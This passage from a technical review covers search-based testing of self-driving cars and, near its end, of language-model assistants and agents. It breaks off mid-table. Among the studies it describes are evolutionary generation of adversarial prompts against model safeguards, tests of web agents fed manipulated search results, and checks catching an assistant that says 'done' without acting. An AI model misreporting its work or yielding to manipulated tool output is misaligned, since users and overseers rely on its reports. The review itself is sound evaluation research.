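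MOSA and FITEST were at a disadvantage in this experiment because they had to fix the entire sequence of changes before the drive began, while MORLOT could choose each change in response to the traffic. With about 15 possible changes at each step, there are more than 10²³ possible sequences for even 20 steps.

The experiment is therefore good evidence that reacting to the tested car during the drive helps, but weaker evidence that reinforcement learning is better than evolutionary search. A fairer comparison would be with an evolutionary search for simple rules for reacting, such as making the vehicle in front brake whenever the tested car comes close.

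Ul Haq kept each change small so that the scenes would stay realistic. Fog, for example, rises in steps of 2.5 on a scale from 0 to 100, but 40 steps still take the scene from clear air to the heaviest fog. Whether that could happen on a real road depends on how long a step lasts.

He says he tested only one driving system because the computing time exceeded 600 hours and because most of the others on the leaderboard drove so badly that even random search found many violations.

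### Simple models in place of the simulator

AmbieGen runs most of its search without the driving simulator. To test the lane-keeping car, it builds roads from straight and curved segments and uses a few equations of motion to estimate how far a car would drift from the centre of its lane. It uses NSGA-II to search for roads with a large estimated drift and a shape unlike the others. It runs only the finished roads in the BeamNG simulator, where a test counts as a failure if more than 85% of the car leaves the lane.

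Humeniuk and colleagues compared AmbieGen with random search and with Frenetic, a road generator that had done well in a tool competition. The first three columns of figures are averages over 30 runs, and the last is calculated from them.

| Method | Roads generated | Valid roads | Failures | Failures per 100 valid roads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AmbieGen | 150 | 138 | 14 | 10 |
| Frenetic | 190 | 136 | 14 | 10 |
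| Random search | 87 | 65 | 8 | 12 |

AmbieGen found significantly more failures than random search, with an effect equivalent to an Â of 0.83, because it generated twice as many valid roads. Its roads were not more dangerous on average.

The reason is how the experiment set up random search. Both methods scored about 5,100 candidate roads with the simple equations before submitting any. AmbieGen then submitted about seven roads, while random search submitted only its best one. At the speed reported for the evolutionary searches, scoring that many roads takes more than a minute, so random search probably spent much of its two hours scoring roads it never submitted. If it had submitted its best seven, the gap might have been much smaller. The failures random search found were about as varied as AmbieGen's.

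An evolutionary search that used BeamNG itself to score every road did worst, finding fewer failures than random search with the simple equations. In this experiment, therefore, having a fast model mattered more than the choice between evolutionary and random search. The model did not have to be accurate. Even after tuning, the largest gap between its predicted path and the simulated one averaged about 14 metres, on a map 200 metres across.

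The robot had to cross a room 50 metres square that contained 50 walls. AmbieGen searched for rooms in which the shortest route to the goal was as long as possible, assuming that a long route has many turns and is hard to follow. After 20,000 evaluations, its longest routes averaged about 250 metres, compared with 159 metres for random search. AmbieGen produced 9 failures per run, compared with 2 for random search.

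Here the two hours covered only generating the rooms, not the simulations that followed. Humeniuk and colleagues had also removed waypoints from the robot's planned route to make its task harder, so some of the failures may come from that change rather than from a weakness the robot would have in normal use.

### The boundary between safe and hazardous behaviour

MLCSHE searches for the point at which errors by Pylot's obstacle detector become dangerous. Sharifi and colleagues replace the detector's output with invented detections of up to two obstacles. Eleven variables describe each obstacle, including its type, its position in the image, and when it appears and disappears. Seven more describe the scene, including the weather and the shape of the road, for a total of 29. A drive counts as unsafe if the car comes within 1.5 metres of the vehicle in front.

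The search looks for combinations around which about 10% of drives are unsafe. For each candidate, it takes the combinations simulated nearby and computes a 95% confidence interval for the share that is unsafe. If L and U are the ends of this interval, the score to minimise is

score = max(|L − 0.1|, |U − 0.1|) / 0.9

An interval from 5% to 15% gives a score of about 0.06. A score below 0.10 means that the whole interval lies between 1% and 19%.

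The table gives the average number of boundary points that each method found. Two points counted as distinct only if they differed by more than 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Score below | MLCSHE | Genetic algorithm | Random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.03 | 0 | 3.8 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 19.4 | 9.2 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 57.5 | 18.8 | 0.5 |
| 0.20 | 101.6 | 29.8 | 17.0 |

MLCSHE does best at all but the strictest thresholds. Its count was still rising when the budget ran out, while the genetic algorithm's had levelled off. The looser thresholds are the relevant ones for a run-time monitor, because many points spread along the boundary are more useful to it than a few very close to the boundary in one place.

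No method could have met the strictest threshold, which required the interval to lie between 9.1% and 10.9%. By the usual formula, an interval that narrow takes about 4,300 simulated combinations in one small neighbourhood. Each run had only 1,300 in total and took about two and a half days with two simulations running at a time.

The same arithmetic puts random search at a disadvantage. Even a score of 0.10 requires about 43 simulated neighbours, and random search scatters its tests over 29 variables, so few tests have that many. It may have tested many combinations close to the boundary that had too few neighbours to be scored as close. A fairer test for this purpose would train a monitor on each method's simulations and compare how well the monitors predict unsafe drives.

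The comparison with the genetic algorithm depends partly on the settings. Sharifi and colleagues tuned MLCSHE on two benchmark problems, but took the genetic algorithm's settings from the literature, including a mutation rate of only 1%. A low rate makes it harder for a search to leave a region it has already explored, but they report that higher rates made the genetic algorithm behave more like random search and perform worse.

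### Collisions that no driver could have avoided

A search that rewards collisions will also find some that reveal no fault in the car. Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van 15 metres ahead of a car doing 15 m/s. At a deceleration of 6 m/s², as in the earlier braking example, the car needs 18.75 metres to stop even if it brakes instantly. If the search can vary when the pedestrian appears, it will favour scenes like this one, because stepping out later makes the impact harder.

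One remedy is to restrict what other road users can do. In the MORLOT experiment, Ul Haq wrote constraints by hand to rule out trivial violations, such as a pedestrian who runs into the car. Someone has to think of each case in advance, and strict constraints can also exclude real dangers from the tests, since people sometimes run into the road.

A tester could instead calculate which scenes to discard. With the same brakes, a car travelling at v metres per second cannot stop for anything that first becomes visible less than v²/12 metres ahead. But this rule would also discard scenes in which the car could not stop only because it was going too fast. A careful driver might slow down beside a row of parked vans, and at 10 m/s the car in the example could stop within 8.4 metres if it braked at once.

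Ul Haq describes a method by Calò and colleagues for finding avoidable collisions. It first searches for a collision, then for a different configuration of the same driving system that avoids it in the same scene. Finding such a configuration shows the developer that the system could have done better, but the collision may still be avoidable even if the second search finds none. A configuration that avoids one collision may also be worse elsewhere. For example, a car could avoid most collisions by driving too slowly to be useful.

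Ben Abdessalem and colleagues accept that physical limits may make some failures of the braking system unavoidable, so their 731 critical scenes may include collisions that the system could not have prevented. They suggest using such results to warn drivers, for example to drive below 30 km/h on bends in residential areas. The engineers at IEE also noted that a camera with a wider field of view, or a second camera, could detect pedestrians on bends sooner. This might prevent some collisions that changes to the braking software could not.

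## Replications, competitions and the limits of simulators

Researchers who build a testing tool usually also run the experiments comparing it with other tools, typically in a single simulator. A collision they report may not recur in a second run, in another simulator or on a real road.

### Competitions for cars and drones

In competitions, the organisers run all the tools under the same conditions. The yearly workshop on search-based testing (formerly SBST, now SBFT) has had a self-driving car track since 2021. In its original task, each tool generates roads designed to make a car with a lane-keeping system leave its lane in the BeamNG simulator. A road must be continuous, fit on the map and not cross itself.

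In *SBFT Tool Competition 2023 Cyber Physical Systems Track* (2023), the organisers score both the failures and their diversity, so a tool gains little by repeating the same sharp bend. In *SBFT Tool Competition 2024* (Biagiola and Klikovits, 2024), three tools (AmbieGenVAE, CRAG and OptAngle) competed against two driving agents.

In 2025 the task changed to test selection. *ICST Tool Competition 2025* (Birchler, Klikovits and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition at ICST, a software-testing conference, in which five tools had to choose which tests from an existing set were worth running. The organisers compared the tools with a baseline. Their slides, *SBFT/ICST Tool Competition*, list the measures, including the share of selected tests that fail and the diversity of the selection. The tests came from SensoDat, a collection of 32,580 roads that three search-based generators had produced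 and BeamNG had already simulated.

For the 2026 edition, Aryan, Birchler and colleagues (2026), in *SBFT Tool Competition 2026*, asked tools to put the tests in an order that reveals failures early. If a set has n tests, of which m fail, and the i-th failing test is in position TFᵢ, the score is

APFD = 1 − (Σ TFᵢ)/(n·m) + 1/(2n)

If two of ten tests fail, the score is 0.85 when they run first and third, and 0.40 when they run fourth and ninth. A random order averages 0.5.

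The only entry, ITEP4SDC, averaged 0.79, compared with 0.50 for random order, and reached the first failure in 62% less simulation time. But these averages cover only the 5,941 of 41,600 test sets (14%) that it managed to order. If a team used a random order for the rest, the average score would be about 0.54. Aryan and colleagues had not found why the tool failed on the others. If it worked mainly on certain kinds of test set, such as small ones, even the comparison on the sets it did order may be unfair.

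Tools in the drone track still have to generate tests. The first edition ranked them by the number and severity of the faults they revealed, and by the complexity, diversity and running time of the tests. According to *SBFT Tool Competition 2025 UAV Testing Track* (2025), the second edition had two entries, which the organisers compared with each other and with a baseline in three case studies. With so few entries, a win is better evidence of how one tool performs on one task than of how well its kind of search works. In 2026 both SBFT and ICST held drone tracks.

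### Which roads are hard

Tools that select or order tests need to predict which roads will make the car fail. In *The Role of Road Features and Vehicle Dynamics in Cost-Effective Autonomous Vehicles*, Crespo-Rodriguez, Birchler and colleagues (2026) studied this with 6,122 SensoDat tests, half of which had made the car drift out of its lane. They combined features of the road, such as curvature and segment length, with features of the drive, such as speed and steering. They used instance space analysis, which places tests on a map according to their features, to see which features separate failures from passes. Classifiers trained on both kinds of feature predicted the outcome better than those trained on either kind alone.

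The features of the drive can be measured only after the car has driven the road, so for a new road a tester has only the weaker predictor. This limits the use that Crespo-Rodriguez and colleagues present, which is to predict outcomes without running the tests. The combined predictor could still help with regression testing, where a team repeats old tests on a new version of the software and has records from the previous version. The result also covers only the roads that the three generators produce, which have no junctions or roundabouts.

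### When the same test gives different verdicts

A flaky test passes in one run and fails in another with no change to the test or the software. In *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023) measured how common such tests are in two simulators, CARLA and BeamNG. They ran 1,000 random tests ten times each in four set-ups, but limited a fifth to 100 tests because it used TransFuser, which takes 12 minutes per run. They fixed random seeds and traffic-light timing wherever the simulator allowed it.

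A test is hard flaky if its verdict changes between runs. Its soft flakiness is the difference between its highest and lowest scores. Suppose a car must stay more than 0.5 metres from other vehicles, and in three runs its smallest distance is 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 metres. The soft flakiness is 0.5 metres, and the test is also hard flaky because only the third run fails.

The table gives the percentage of tests that were hard flaky for each requirement.

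| Driving system and simulator | Stay in lane | Avoid vehicles | Avoid objects | Reach destination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in driver, CARLA | 6.0 | 6.6 | 16.3 | 4.0 |
| Pylot, CARLA | 1.2 | 6.4 | 0 | 0 |
| TransFuser, CARLA | 40 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Built-in driver, BeamNG with traffic | 66.9 | 74.4 | 32.8 | 22.7 |
| Built-in driver, BeamNG on an empty road | 0.9 | not tested | not tested | not tested |

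The last row shows the set-up of the SBFT car competition, so flakiness probably has little effect on the competition's results. Birchler, Khatiri and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software*, likewise found that 1% to 5% of their tests were flaky, depending on how they defined a failure.

Amini and colleagues conclude that BeamNG is flakier than CARLA, but the two set-ups used different built-in drivers, and BeamNG gave the researchers less control over other vehicles. They also conclude that a modular system such as Pylot is less flaky than an end-to-end one such as TransFuser, because its conventional controller can smooth out the networks' errors. The table supports this for lane keeping but not for avoiding vehicles, where the two systems had similar rates.

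Two of the researchers watched videos of 40 flaky tests to see what differed between runs. In one test, the streets disappeared and the car was no longer on the ground. In 11, a vehicle suddenly became unstable, for example by spinning on the spot. In the other 28, every run looked like normal driving, but the car might hit another vehicle in one run and miss it in the next. A tester therefore cannot remove all flakiness by discarding runs that look impossible.

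### What flakiness does to a search

Flakiness can hide failures or inflate their number, depending on how often the tester runs each test. If a scene ends in a collision in one run out of ten, a single run will probably miss it, but running the scene ten times and keeping the worst score gives a 65% chance of revealing it.

An evolutionary search can also select a scene as dangerous because of one chance collision. Suppose each of 100 scenes has a 1% chance of a collision. If the search runs each scene once, there is a 63% chance of at least one collision. The search will then mutate the scene that had the collision, although it is no more dangerous than the others. The search may also drop a scene that causes a collision in 30% of runs, because that scene will pass its only run 70% of the time.

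Amini and colleagues measured the effect of repeating tests, but only for random search. Pylot came too close to another vehicle in 19 of 1,000 tests when they ran each test once, and in 66 when they ran each test ten times and kept the worst score. For BeamNG's built-in driver, lane-keeping failures rose from 240 to 669. Researchers often compare testing methods by the number of failures they find, and repeating each test roughly tripled that number for the same method.

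Few of these failures were repeatable. Among the 1,000 tests that Amini and colleagues used to measure flakiness, 64 Pylot tests passed the check for avoiding vehicles in some runs and failed it in others. If the 66 failures come from the same tests, as matching totals for BeamNG suggest, only about two tests failed in all ten runs.

The results for CARLA's built-in driver are hard to reconcile with each other. Failures to avoid other vehicles rose from none to 645, but repeating a test can add a failure only if the verdict changes between runs, and just 66 tests had mixed verdicts. The study's largest effects come from this set-up, so the figures for Pylot and BeamNG are better evidence.

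Repeating every test also took ten times as many simulations. At the rate Amini and colleagues observed, 10,000 different Pylot tests run once each would find about 190 failures, nearly three times as many as 1,000 tests run ten times each. With a fixed number of simulations, a tester might find more failures by running each test once and repeating only the ones that fail. The repeats would show which failures recur reliably enough to help a developer look for the cause.

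### Remedies for flaky tests

Birchler, Khatiri and colleagues discarded their flaky tests, which makes a dataset cleaner but can hide real dangers. A car that hits a cyclist in three out of ten runs has a fault worth investigating if the runs differ only in ways that real drives do.

Amini and colleagues instead trained classifiers to predict which tests are flaky, so that a search can repeat only those. For Pylot, a classifier given the test and the scores from one run found 76% of the flaky tests, and 92% of the tests it labelled flaky really were. They then added classifiers to random search, one to decide after the first run whether to repeat a test and another to decide when to stop.

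With Pylot, this search used 3,631 simulations, compared with 7,391 for a simple rule that stops once two scores differ by less than a threshold, and 10,000 for repeating every test. With BeamNG, it used slightly more than the simple rule. It found more dangerous scores than a search that ran each test once, but less dangerous ones than a search that ran every test ten times. The classifiers also needed training data from 10,000 simulations per set-up. At 5.6 minutes per simulation, that is about 39 days of computing for Pylot, so the classifiers save time only if a team can reuse them in many searches.

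### The same scene in two simulators

Even a failure that happens in every run may be due to how one simulator models the car or the road. Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues (2020), in *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic*, repeated a search-based test of a driver-assistance system in PreScan and in a second commercial simulator, Pro-SiVIC. As the title suggests, two simulations of the same car and road are not identical.

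*SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) measured how often simulators disagree. It paired a detailed simulator, which models the vehicle's sensors and physics, with a simpler one that is 1.8 to 4 times as fast and gives the driving system the true positions of objects. For Autoware Mini, a complete driving system, the pair was CARLA and a basic simulator that comes with the software. For FrenetiX, which plans the car's path, the pair was BeamNG and CommonRoad.

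The two simulators gave the same verdict on 78.5% of scenes for Autoware Mini and 62.3% for FrenetiX, but nearly all of these were passes. Only 1.7% of scenes failed in both simulators, which is about 4% to 7% of the scenes that failed in at least one. Some of this disagreement may be flakiness, since rerunning a scene in the same simulator can also change the verdict.

A fast simulator can report false failures and miss real ones. Sorokin and colleagues write that the one they studied missed failures more often than it reported false ones, but their precision and recall figures imply the opposite. Missed failures are more serious for a tester because nobody repeats a test that seemed safe, whereas a second simulation can expose a false alarm.

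One remedy is to trust a failure more if two simulators agree on it. *Two is Better Than One* (2023) introduced "digital siblings", a method that searches separately in two simulators and builds a feature map from each search, much as DeepHyperion does. It then transfers tests between the simulators and merges the maps, giving priority to tests with the same outcome in both. Together, the two simulators predicted the failures of a digital twin (a simulator built to match a particular vehicle) better than either did alone.

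*Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) suggests that tests on which simulators agree should also be less flaky. However, running two simulators takes more resources, and requiring agreement may hide a real failure that only one of them can model, such as a skid on a wet bend, which will not appear in a simulator with simple tyre physics.

### Choosing a simulator for each test

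SimFusion saves time by using the fast simulator only where it is likely to be right. Sorokin and colleagues first run a sample of scenes in both simulators and train a classifier to predict whether the two will agree. During an NSGA-II search, a scene runs in the fast simulator if the predicted probability of agreement is above 0.8, and in the detailed one otherwise. They then check all reported failures in the detailed simulator, which removes the false alarms.

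The table compares SimFusion with searches that used only one simulator and with a search that used a surrogate model to skip some of the detailed simulations. It shows the average number of confirmed failures over six runs.

| Scene | Hours per run | Fast simulator only | Detailed simulator only | Surrogate model | SimFusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crossing | 3 | 17 | 76 | 164 | 247 |
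| Car cutting in | 2.5 | 0 | 129 | 88 | 177 |
| Lane change on a motorway | 6 | 6 | 16 | 37 | 44 |

SimFusion also found more kinds of failure. When Sorokin and colleagues grouped similar failures into clusters, SimFusion found failures in 88% to 100% of the clusters, compared with 60% to 83% for the detailed simulator alone. In the pedestrian scene, the surrogate search found more than twice as many failures as the detailed simulator, but they fell into only 11% of the clusters, so most of them were alike.

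SimFusion's classifier helps, but most of the improvement over the detailed simulator alone seems to come from mixing fast and slow tests. Sorokin and colleagues instead attribute the improvement to the classifier rather than to having two simulators. When they chose the simulator for each scene at random as a control, SimFusion's lead over random choice was only 17% for Autoware Mini and 22% for FrenetiX. Applied to the averages in the table, these percentages mean that random choice would already give about 70% of the improvement.

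The time limits also exclude training the classifier, which took 7.4 hours for the pedestrian scene. Spreading that time over six searches raises the average time per confirmed failure from 44 to 62 seconds, still well below the 99 seconds of the surrogate search. For a team that runs only one search, the average would be about 152 seconds, slightly more than the 142 seconds of the detailed simulator, which needs no preparation.

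SimFusion still misses some failures. When Sorokin and colleagues took a sample of scenes that had passed in the fast simulator and reran them in the detailed one, 20% failed in the pedestrian scene and 16% failed for FrenetiX. A higher threshold would send more scenes to the detailed simulator and so miss fewer failures, but it would slow the search.

### From simulated traffic to real vehicles

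A detailed simulator can also miss failures because its traffic is too simple. The other cars usually follow a script or a few fixed rules, while on a real road they respond to the tested car. Cavaleri, Gambi and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles*, give an example in which an automated car avoids a scripted one. When they replace the scripted car with a second automated car that has the same start and destination, the two collide because each keeps adjusting to the other. Scripted traffic can also inflate the number of failures, since a scripted car that never brakes may cause a crash that a human driver would have prevented.

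Their tool, EVITA, uses NSGA-II to find scenes with many different interactions between as few automated cars as possible. It counts an interaction when a car substantially changes its planned path, probably because of something nearby, such as another car or a traffic light. In tests with FrenetiX and the industrial system Baidu Apollo, EVITA produced a greater variety of interactions than DoppelTest, an earlier tool for testing several automated cars together. Greater variety makes a search more likely to find such collisions, but all the cars in a scene are automated, which is not yet true of most traffic.

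Only physical tests can show whether a simulated failure happens in reality. For drones, *SensoDat* (2024) reports that simulated flights differ both from real ones and from one another. For cars, *Mind the Gap!* (Stocco and colleagues, 2021) studies the question with Donkey Car, a 1:16-scale radio-controlled car that comes with a simulator modelled on it. Researchers can train a lane-keeping network and test it in the simulator and on the physical car without endangering anyone. The comparison covers only lane keeping by a small, slow car, so it cannot show whether simulated collisions with pedestrians would happen with a full-sized one.

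### Spurious failures and failure rules

A test can also fail because it requires something the system was never meant to do. *Test Generation Strategies for Building Failure Models and Explaining Spurious Failures* (Jodat, Chandar and colleagues, 2023) calls a failure spurious if the test breaks an assumption about the system's environment. For example, an autopilot cannot make an aircraft climb while the pilot holds its nose down. Spurious failures inflate a tool's results and use up simulations that could have tested the system's main functions. As with invalid images, the tester often does not know all the assumptions in advance.

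Jodat and colleagues address this by learning simple rules that describe when a system fails, then asking whether each rule describes a fault or an unreasonable test. They generate many tests and avoid running them all by using several surrogate models, relying at each point on whichever is currently the most accurate. A rule-learning algorithm then looks for conditions that separate the failures from the passes.

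For the autopilot, one rule predicts a failure if the pilot keeps the nose pointing steeply down and the throttle almost closed for the first 300 seconds. The aircraft's handbook confirms that it cannot climb like this, so these failures are spurious. For software that shares a network connection among video calls and other traffic, another rule predicts a failure when three particular classes of traffic together use more than 75% of their maximum bandwidth. An expert confirmed that no design could cope with this, so testers can use the rule to decide which tests to avoid, and users can use it to see how much traffic the connection can carry.

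Across four benchmark models and two larger systems, the learned models predicted test outcomes correctly 83% of the time on average. They recognised 88% of the failures, but only 72% of the tests they predicted would fail actually did. Using such a model to discard tests automatically would therefore remove many that the system passes, along with any real faults in the same region. The systems were control models and network software rather than self-driving cars, so it is still unclear how well the method works for a camera-based system.

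The rules also don't show whether a failure is spurious or real. A rule that a car fails above 15 m/s in dense fog could describe a physical limit or a badly trained detector, and someone who knows the system has to decide which. Flakiness seems to be less of a problem. In the doctoral thesis *Advancing Cyber-Physical Systems Testing with Machine Learning*, Jodat (2026) learned rules from repeated runs of the same tests and reports that flakiness had little effect on the rules. But a stable rule can still describe a simulator flaw that appears in every run.

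## Language models as systems under test and as search operators

A test in a driving simulator is a list of numbers, and its result is a distance or a speed. A large language model, a neural network trained on huge amounts of text, takes text as input and returns text. A search therefore has to vary the wording of a prompt without changing the request, and it has to score answers that have no single correct wording.

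*STELLAR* (Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues, 2026) applied evolutionary search to this problem. The researchers tested standalone language models with unsafe requests, and also tested two in-car assistants that recommend places to go. One assistant is open source and takes its venues from a Yelp dataset. The other is an industrial system from BMW, where three of the four researchers work, and it looks venues up online.

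### Turning a prompt into features

STELLAR evolves lists of features instead of mutating sentences, and a language model called the generator writes a sentence from each list. Content features describe what the driver wants, such as the type of venue, the cuisine and the rating. Style features include politeness and slang. Perturbations imitate the errors of speech and speech recognition, such as missing words, fillers like "hm", and words that sound like the intended one.

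A feature with ordered values is encoded as a fraction. If the possible ratings are 3.5, 4, 4.5 and 5, a rating of 4 becomes 1/4, because it is one step above the lowest of four values. Mutation can then shift it to a nearby rating. Venue types have no order, so mutation replaces "bar" with any other type at random. Crossover swaps values, such as the cuisines, between two lists. Fixed rules then remove combinations that make no sense, such as a cuisine in a request for car repair.

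Changing the style or adding a perturbation should not change the request's meaning. Changing a content feature does, but the oracle can read the new value from the list and use it to determine the expected result. Both cases depend on the generator writing a sentence that expresses the features, which is not guaranteed. Two experts reviewed 50 sample requests and judged 93.5% of them valid on average. At that rate, a run of 1,000 tests would contain about 65 invalid requests, and the oracle may count some of them as failures.

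A perturbation can also delete a word that is essential to the meaning. The team's later study, *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications*, gives the example of a driver who says "Turn the headlights and the reading light in front left and rear left". According to the feature list, the lights should go on, and the study counts the assistant's leaving them off as a failure. The request does not include the word "on", though a person might guess it because the lights were off.

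### A second model as the oracle

Counting matching words is a poor oracle because two good answers to the same question may have hardly any words in common. Human judging is impractical because a single run produces about 1,000 answers. Sorokin and colleagues therefore used another language model, GPT-4o-mini, as the judge.

For the navigation assistants, the judge grades whether the answer is relevant to the request (R), whether it is direct (D) and whether it offers a next step (P). The first fitness score combines the grades:

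f₁ = 0.55R + 0.30D + 0.15P

The weights come from people's overall verdicts on sample answers. A second score, f₂, compares the recommended venue with the requested features and counts the venue type twice. It needs no judge for the answer's wording. A test fails if either score is below 0.75.

Suppose a driver asks for an Italian restaurant rated 4 and the assistant offers a Chinese restaurant rated 4. Sorokin and colleagues give this substitution as an example of a failure, but the venue type and rating match, so f₂ is at least 3/4 and the test passes on f₂. If the three possible grades count as 1, 0.5 and 0, the test fails only if the judge detects the mistake and marks the answer as partially relevant, which lowers f₁ to 0.725. A correct recommendation in a very long-winded answer scores 0.70 and also counts as a failure, so the totals mix serious errors with matters of taste.

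For unsafe requests, the judge rates each answer from 0 (unsafe) to 1 (safe), and the search minimises this rating as its fitness function. After the search, the judge acts as the test oracle, giving a yes-or-no verdict on each answer, and these verdicts determine the failure count. A model can be good at one of these tasks and bad at the other. DeepSeek-V3, for example, was the most accurate judge for yes-or-no verdicts, with an F1 score of 0.80, but scored only 0.40 on graded ratings.

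F1 combines precision, the share of the judge's positive verdicts that are right, with recall, the share of actual positives it finds. On 1,000 answers from a public safety dataset, GPT-4o-mini scored 0.79. For navigation, ten BMW participants rated 30 question-and-answer pairs, and the judge scored 0.71 against their majority verdicts. With only 30 pairs, the true figure could easily be 0.10 higher or lower. The participants did not always agree with each other. Their Fleiss' kappa, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 perfect agreement, was 0.62 for relevance and 0.69 for the next step, but only 0.43 for directness.

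### Failures found per budget

Sorokin and colleagues compared STELLAR with random search and with T-wise, a combinatorial method designed to cover all combinations of values for any four features. For the safety tests they added ASTRAL, an earlier tool that works through a table of feature combinations without learning from the results. Each run lasted two hours for safety and three for navigation, and they repeated each run six times.

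STELLAR found more failures than every baseline on every system. On average, its tests failed 2.2 times as often as the best baseline's for safety and 2.5 times as often for navigation. In the safety tests, the share that failed ranged from 27% for GPT-5-Chat to 80% for Mistral 7B, a much smaller model. At 1,000 tests per run, that would be 270 to 800 failures in two hours. Some of the failures in BMW's system, such as failed server calls, had little to do with language.

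The later study repeated the experiments with newer models and a two-hour limit throughout. It also added two assistants that control a car's windows, lights and heating, one open source and the other a BMW prototype. The table shows the average number of failures for GPT-4o on four of the five systems. The "Diversified" version rewards distance from earlier failures and replaces weak tests with the most unusual of several random ones.

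| System | STELLAR | Diversified | T-wise | Random search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 216 | 114 | 79 | 77 |
| Navigation, open source | 47 | 42 | 22 | 22 |
| Navigation, BMW | 152 | 134 | 97 | 103 |
| Car control, open source | 82 | 43 | 61 | 19 |

The choice of baseline affects the comparison most for car control. STELLAR found over four times as many failures as random search on the open-source assistant, but only a third more than T-wise. On BMW's car-control prototype, guided search was not significantly better than unguided testing for two of the three models. With GPT-5, for instance, the diversified search averaged 29 failures, compared with 36 for T-wise and 32 for random search.

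STELLAR's failures were also more alike. In the safety tests with GPT-OSS-120B, they covered 25% of the clusters of similar failures, compared with 54% for random search. The comparison used equal numbers of failures from each method, so a developer who read only 20 reports from either would see more variety in those from random search. But STELLAR found 155 failures to random search's 21, and its full set does not necessarily cover fewer kinds of failure.

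### When the judge is wrong

The search rewards a low score from the judge, whether or not the answer deserves it. Suppose an assistant answers 10% of requests badly, whatever their style. The judge catches all the bad answers, but it also fails 5% of the good answers to formal or neutral requests and 30% of the good answers to slang requests. It would report failures in 22% of random tests spread evenly over the three styles, and in 37% of tests from a search that had converged on slang. The search would appear to find 68% more failures than random testing, although both would find real failures at the same 10% rate.

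This could account for part of STELLAR's advantage. Sorokin and colleagues checked the judge on answers separate from those the search had selected. They sorted samples of the failures in BMW's navigation system into types by hand but do not report how many were false alarms.

Researchers also use evolutionary search to generate adversarial prompts that test a model's safeguards. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared automated judges with people on 6,642 replies to adversarial prompts. Another judge had already flagged these replies as harmful, and the automated judges did little better than chance on them.

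Judges do much better when they have something definite to compare an answer with. In *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026), a judge decided whether a reported security flaw matched the evidence for a known one. Two security researchers labelled 50 reports without seeing the judge's verdicts. The judge agreed with them on 48 and rejected two that they had accepted. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) compared three judges with the majority verdict of three people on 200 samples of work by coding agents, which are language models that edit and run software. The judges agreed strongly with the people on concrete questions, such as whether the agent had exhausted its resources. They struggled to decide whether the agent had followed its instructions, because that requires tracking every action through a long log.

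Mughal and Bilal (2026) argue in *LLM-Based Test Oracles* that how much trust an oracle deserves depends on what a tester could cite to defend its verdict. They reviewed 83 studies in which language models write or act as oracles for software, excluding tests of language models themselves. In just over half, the oracle reached its verdict without any specification. In STELLAR's navigation tests, a tester could defend a verdict from f₂ by citing the requested features, while f₁ rests on criteria that BMW's experts helped to choose. A failure on f₂ is therefore easier to defend, even though both use numbers between 0 and 1 and the same threshold.

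A team can check a candidate judge before starting a search. *AltRA-Test* (2026) tried 45 combinations of models and prompting techniques on 300 items with known answers, and only nine were at least as accurate as the average human annotator, who got 94% right. Its statistical test of whether a model can replace a human annotator accepted eight of those nine and none of the other 36. The test requires human annotations but not known answers, and *AltRA-Test* advises against using it when annotators hardly agree with one another.

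A judge that passes such a check may still do worse on the answers a search selects. A fair comparison would therefore have people check a random sample of the failures reported by each method. For example, if a search reports 250 failures and random search reports 100, and people confirm 60% and 80% of the samples respectively, the methods have found about 150 and 80 real failures. The ratio between them then falls from 2.5 to about 1.9.

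### Assistants and agents that act

When an assistant carries out an action, a program can check the result. In the car-control tests, f₂ compares the car's final state with the requested one and checks that nothing else changed. It can detect when an assistant replies "done" without closing the window, which a judge reading only the reply would miss. The judge still grades the wording, and its F1 score in these tests was 0.96, much higher than for navigation. The state check depends on the feature list, so it cannot determine whether a request with a missing word was clear enough to carry out.

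*Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (2026) applies standard software testing to agents. Its method records each step the agent takes, replaces the language model's replies with fixed ones so that a test runs the same way every time, and checks the steps with assertions (conditions that must hold). The tests don't need a language model to judge the output, but with fixed replies they can't show how the real model would respond to new wording. The evidence so far comes from case studies, with no count of the faults the method finds or misses.

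Tests of agents can be impossible to fail, and such tests would make any agent look safe. *SafeSearch* (2025), which tests agents that search the web, runs each candidate test on a baseline agent, once with a normal search tool and once with a manipulated one. It keeps a test only if the harmful outcome occurs with the manipulated tool and not with the normal one. This removes tests that no agent would fail, but it also removes tests that the baseline agent passes and another agent might fail.

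### Language models inside the search

A language model can also help to run the search. Ordinary mutation might raise a pedestrian's speed by half a metre per second, whereas a language model can rewrite the whole scene and change several related details together, though the new scene may not run. Sartaj and Ali list several projects that use language models for mutation or crossover, including some that improve programs, and conclude that their effectiveness in search-based software engineering remains understudied. They also cite a comparison on unit tests for ordinary code, in which tools based on language models covered less of the code than other tools but detected more of the faults deliberately inserted into it.

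*An LLM-Empowered Adaptive Evolutionary Algorithm For Multi-Component Deep Learning Systems* (Tian, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives GPT-4 a more limited role in testing driving systems. The paper's tool, µMOEA, prompts GPT-4 to write the first generation of scenes from a description of the format, the permitted values and the aim of disturbing the tested car. When the best scenes stop changing for several generations, µMOEA sends GPT-4 examples of scenes that caused violations and scenes that did not, and prompts it for new ones that differ from both. If the new scenes are too similar to the old ones, µMOEA prompts it again.

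Mutation and crossover still follow fixed rules, but how the rules apply depends on the scores. Scenes with high scores are more likely to take part in crossover, and scenes with low scores are more likely to mutate. Within a scene, the tool makes small changes to the parts that score well and large changes to the rest.

Tian and colleagues tested Baidu Apollo, an industrial driving system, in 24-hour simulator runs. They compared µMOEA with two reduced versions of itself and with MOSAT, an earlier tool with the same first author. MOSAT starts from random scenes and uses NSGA-II with conventional operators and fixed thresholds. The table gives averages per run.

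| Method | Scenes | Violations | Scenes per violation | Types of violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
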